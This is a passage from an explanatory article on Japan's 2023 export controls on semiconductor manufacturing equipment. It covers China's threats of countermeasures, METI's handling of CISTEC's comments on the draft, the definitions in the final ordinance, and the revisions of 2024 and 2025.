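No government is known to have filed a formal comment on the draft. Friendly governments had less need to do so. Nishimura said on 31 March that Japan had already discussed the measure with allies and partners and had obtained "a certain degree of understanding". The Chinese commerce ministry's May statement, carried in Xinhua's *China opposes Japan's export control measures for semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), says that Chinese industry submitted comments but does not mention any from the ministry. The ministry sometimes takes part in foreign consultations and announces it. In April 2026, for example, it sent the European Commission comments on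 a cybersecurity law, according to the ministry's *Spokesperson's Remarks on the Proposal for Revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act*.

### Threats of countermeasures

The China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA) threatened to ask the Chinese government for "resolute countermeasures" if Japan went ahead with the controls. It published its statement in Chinese, English and Japanese (CSIA, 2023). The Japanese version is a little softer, in which the association would have "no choice but to" make the appeal.

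China restricted chip-related trade in 2023 but did not publicly link any measure to the Japanese ordinance. Days before METI issued the final text, China barred some domestic firms from using chips made by the American company Micron. In July it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would require licences. Many observers saw this as retaliation for the American, Dutch and Japanese controls. The licensing applied to every destination, and Beijing said it was not aimed at any particular country, as Nishimura had said of Japan's controls.

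The warnings resumed whenever Japan considered further controls. China objected to new proposals in April 2024 (TechNode, *China urges Japan to re-evaluate export controls on semiconductors*, 2024). That September, *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) reported that Toyota feared being caught up in a Chinese response. When Japan announced controls on more than ten further items in April 2025, Beijing again promised "necessary measures" (Bloomberg Government, *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls*, 2025).

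China imposed export controls aimed specifically at Japan in 2026, but gave other reasons. In January it tightened controls on exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. MOFCOM's *Spokesperson's Remarks on Tightening Controls on Dual-Use Items Exports to Japan* attributes this to the Japanese leader's remarks about Taiwan. In February China put 20 Japanese organisations on a restricted list and another 20 on a watch list. MOFCOM's *Spokesperson's Remarks on Relevant Export Control Measures Targeting Japan* describes these lists as a response to Japan's "remilitarization". China issued further lists in June.

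## METI's answers and the final ordinance

METI promulgated the final rule on 23 May 2023 as Ordinance No. 25 and issued a circular with it. The law also required it to publish its replies to the comments, which should appear under case 595123022 on the government's e-Gov portal. No accessible copy of the replies is known, so the number of comments and METI's reasons for accepting or rejecting them are unconfirmed. However, the final texts show much of what METI changed.

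### The general objections

The general objections had no visible effect on the ordinance. CISTEC's overview of the draft and METI's summary of the final version list the same 23 items under the same letters of Article 6, so METI did not shorten the list despite the complaint that it was too long.

The complaint about discrimination also remained, since exports to China still needed an individual or specific bulk licence. METI could have followed either of two existing rows in its table of bulk licences. Under the row for certain masks, exporters could use a general type of bulk licence even for the group of destinations that includes China. Under the row for a single lithography entry, they could use only the specific bulk licence for that group. In the final circular, METI put the new machines in the stricter row. It also required applications for China to go to its Tokyo headquarters,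 while regional bureaus handle those for Japan's closest partners.

METI's ordinance still covers parts and accessories. The amendments do not exempt spare parts for machines already sold or orders signed before the rule. CISTEC had also asked whether the control covered only parts designed exclusively for a listed machine or also parts that fit both listed and unlisted machines. The amendments do not answer this question. METI could still approve such exports case by case, as CISTEC wanted, but it is not known to have published a policy on them.

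The final ordinance also has no exemption for older chips, but some tools for ordinary chipmaking are not controlled because METI defined several terms narrowly in the circular.

### How CISTEC's detailed requests fared

CISTEC's second document of 28 April had 16 numbered points. In four, CISTEC only asked whether an entry covered a certain kind of tool or part. In the other 12, it asked METI to define a term, add a limit or change the wording. In May 2023 METI met the main request in three of those 12, met part of the request in one and left eight unmet.

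| Entry | What CISTEC asked for | May 2023 | September 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet cleaning | Define "surface modification" | Met | No change |
| EUV mask inspection | Limit to tools that look for defects | Met | No change |
| EUV pellicles | Define "pellicle" | Met | No change |
| Multi-chamber dry cleaning | Exclude ordinary and back-end tools | Partly met | Limited to cleaning and removal tools |
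| Immersion lithography | Add a limit on overlay accuracy | Not met | Limit added |
| Carbon hard masks | Change "stress" to "compressive stress" | Not met | "Stress" kept |
| Silicon-germanium etching | Define "etching selectivity" | Not met | No change |
| Cobalt plating | Specify film thickness, cobalt content and chip designs | Not met | Limited to tools that process wafers, but extended to a second plating method |
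| Filling with cobalt or tungsten | Define "bottom-up deposition" | Not met | Term dropped for cobalt, kept for tungsten |
| Metal contact layers | Define the term | Not met | No change |
| Barrier films and liners | Limit to certain metals | Not met | No change |
| Selective tungsten or molybdenum growth | Define "selectively, without a barrier film" and replace "inert gas" | Not met | No change |

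CISTEC quoted the draft ordinance's entries for hard masks and dry cleaning in full, so those two can be compared word for word with the final ordinance. Indirect evidence suggests that the draft circular lacked the definitions CISTEC requested. CISTEC cited one of the draft circular's other definitions in its comment on etching, so it had evidently read the document and was unlikely to request definitions already in it. Other commenters may have made the same requests.

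All four concessions are in the circular, so an exporter who read only the ordinance would greatly overestimate how many cleaning machines need a licence.

### The terms METI defined

The wet-cleaning entry covers machines that clean wafers one at a time with liquid and dry them after "surface modification". CISTEC warned that this term could mean almost anything, including cleaning with any liquid other than water, and that most single-wafer wet cleaners might then need a licence. It proposed a definition based on changes to the composition or structure of the wafer's circuit side caused by ions, heat or chemicals, which would exclude the removal of particles or metal contamination.

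METI chose a much narrower definition. Its circular defines surface modification as silylation, a treatment that attaches silicon-containing groups to the surface. Chipmakers use it to make the surface repel water, so that the drying liquid is less likely to pull over tall, thin structures. A machine that altered the surface by heat alone could have met CISTEC's definition but does not meet METI's. This was probably a valuable concession to Japanese makers of cleaning equipment such as Screen.

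CISTEC also asked whether a cleaning unit built into another machine would count, and said a published question-and-answer page would be as acceptable as a definition. The circular does not address built-in units.

CISTEC was more concerned about the dry-cleaning entry. The draft covered equipment with several chambers or stations, designed to use a dry process either to remove oxides from a surface before the next step or to remove contaminants. CISTEC pointed out that many ordinary machines do this, including unlisted dry etchers and back-end machines, which cut up finished wafers and assemble the chips. Its back-end examples were dicing machines, plasma cleaners and the hybrid bonders that join chips directly together. It asked METI to add detailed specifications or delete the text. It also suggested inserting "process" before "chambers" and "wafer" before "surface", which would exclude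 chambers that only move wafers and make clear that the entry was about front-end tools.

The final ordinance keeps the wording that CISTEC quoted and adds none of these words. It does exclude machines already covered by the entry for growing silicon crystal layers, although CISTEC may simply have left that exclusion out of its quotation. The circular then narrows the entry in three ways:

- The chamber that does the cleaning must be separate from any chambers that do other work.
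- Machines that clean by physical methods with an inert gas are excluded.
- Machines designed to strip resist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, are excluded.

The second exclusion partly addresses CISTEC's point that nearly every multi-chamber machine has a supply of cleaning gas or argon. It exempts back-end plasma cleaners that only bombard the surface with argon. But METI did not exclude back-end machines as a class, so a bonding machine with a separate chamber that cleans with a reactive gas would still seem to fall under the entry.

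The draft's entry on EUV mask inspection referred to equipment designed to inspect masks or mask blanks, the unpatterned plates from which masks are made. CISTEC feared that exporters would take this to include tools that measure a mask's dimensions or reflectivity. METI limited the entry to tools that check for defects, including particles. It did not add the accuracy threshold that CISTEC wanted, or the word "specially" before "designed". It also did not say how to tell a newly controlled tool from existing equipment that inspects other masks.

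The draft listed EUV pellicles without defining them. The circular defines a pellicle as a membrane integrated with a frame and designed to protect a mask from particle contamination. This also seems to answer another CISTEC question, whether the film, frame or adhesive would be controlled by itself, since none of them alone fits the definition. The texts do not specify how to classify a mask with a pellicle already attached.

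METI kept the entry for pellicles, although CISTEC doubted that controlling them served much purpose. CISTEC argued that pellicles are useless to a buyer without an EUV machine and that a company can make masks without them.

### The wording METI kept

A carbon hard mask is a tough layer that protects parts of the wafer during etching. The draft covered equipment that uses plasma to deposit such layers if they are more than 100 nanometres thick and have a "stress" below 450 megapascals. CISTEC wrote that if METI meant compressive stress, the ordinance should specify that, but the final text still uses only "stress".

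The choice of word can determine whether a machine needs a licence. A film under compressive stress pushes outwards against the wafer, and a film under tensile stress pulls inwards. The word "stress" covers a film with a tensile stress of 300 megapascals, but "compressive stress" would not. Engineers also often write compressive stress as a negative number. A compressive stress of 600 megapascals then becomes minus 600, which is below 450 if the sign counts and above it if only the size does.

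METI did not add the limit on overlay accuracy (how precisely a machine aligns chip layers) that CISTEC had suggested for immersion lithography machines. Until the 2024 revision, these machines therefore needed a licence regardless of their overlay accuracy.

METI did not define "etching selectivity" either. The threshold is a ratio of 100 to 1 between silicon-germanium and silicon, and the circular says only that exporters should measure it on silicon-germanium containing at least 30% germanium. Because silicon-germanium generally etches faster the more germanium it contains, a machine might exceed the threshold on one permitted test material but not on another.

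CISTEC also thought the entry for barrier films and liners, the thin layers around a chip's metal wiring, was too broad. It proposed limiting the entry to films with a minimum percentage of a metal that melts at 1,500°C or more, but left the number blank for METI to fill in. METI did not add this limit.

For selective tungsten and molybdenum growth, the draft referred to depositing metal in an "inert gas" environment. CISTEC suspected that METI meant physical vapour deposition, in which a machine typically knocks atoms off a solid source and onto the wafer. It questioned whether the argon or nitrogen plasma used for this counts as inert gas and suggested naming the method instead, but METI kept its wording.

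The four points that were only questions also matter to exporters. Three of them concerned tools that work with both EUV and the older 193-nanometre lithography, such as coating and developing machines. The final ordinance covers machines designed to handle resist formulated for EUV, but does not specify whether a machine designed for both kinds of resist is exempt. METI could have answered such questions in its replies without changing either text.

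### Entry into force and the effect on trade

The ordinance took effect on 23 July 2023, two months after promulgation. Exporters had only those two months to adjust, because METI included no transitional rule for existing contracts. METI was more generous in 2025, when it moved some goods and technologies from general to specific bulk licences and let exporters follow the old rules for a further six months.

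METI does not appear to have published how many applications it received for the 23 items, how many it refused or how long it took to decide. Without these figures, Nishimura's prediction that the effect on companies would be limited is hard to check. Total exports of chipmaking equipment to China are a poor substitute because they include unlisted machines.

### The 2024 revision

On 26 April 2024, less than a year after the final ordinance, METI opened a consultation on changes to seven of the 23 items: one lithography, four deposition and two cleaning entries. It promulgated the changes on 8 July, and they took effect on 8 September.

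METI explained that it had considered other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment and wanted companies in different countries to compete under similar rules. CISTEC compared the texts and found that METI had drawn on existing American thresholds and closed the gaps between those and its own. Neither METI nor CISTEC mentioned the 2023 comments in its explanation.

Four of the seven entries were nevertheless ones that CISTEC had wanted changed in 2023, and in two of them the new wording came close to its requests:

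- **Immersion lithography:** METI limited the entry to machines with an overlay error of at most 2.4 nanometres, measured when the same machine prints both layers. Less accurate machines no longer need a licence under this entry. The limit still covers more machines than the 1.5 nanometres in the Dutch rule of June 2023.
- **Dry cleaning:** The entry now applies to "cleaning and removal equipment" with several chambers or stations, and the circular excludes deposition machines. In 2023 CISTEC had proposed "cleaning or surface foreign-matter removal equipment".

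The other two entries changed less in CISTEC's favour. In the hard-mask entry, METI replaced "plasma" with "plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition", a more exact name for the method, but left "stress" unchanged. In the cobalt-plating entry, it did not add the film thickness or cobalt content that CISTEC had asked for. It limited the entry to machines that process semiconductor wafers, but extended it beyond electroplating to electroless plating, which deposits metal chemically, without an electric current.

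The revision loosened some controls and tightened others. METI had previously covered machines that fill gaps with cobalt by chemical vapour deposition only if they left no void or seam larger than 3 nanometres. It removed that condition, which brought less precise cobalt machines under control too. For machines that deposit the metals used to set a transistor's switching voltage, it lowered the threshold for the operating temperature of the source chemical's container from above 45°C to above 30°C, so this entry also covered more machines.

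METI described some of these changes as clarifications, but at least one extended the controls to more equipment. The entry for filling narrow gaps between metal wires with insulator had applied to gaps less than 25 nanometres wide and more than 50 nanometres deep. The new text requires only that the depth be at least equal to the width, so it covers a machine designed for gaps 20 nanometres wide and 30 deep, which the old entry did not.

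The same ordinance added items beyond the original 23, including quantum computers, chips that work at extremely low temperatures, and electron microscopes for imaging chips.

### Changes since 2025

Further additions took effect on 28 May 2025. METI justified them by citing international coordination and the need to keep important and emerging technologies out of military use. The cabinet also amended both orders this time. METI issued another circular on 14 November 2025, most of which took effect on 14 February 2026. METI's correction notice shows that the circular includes a definition of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's computing power, but it is unconfirmed whether the circular changed any of the 23 equipment entries.
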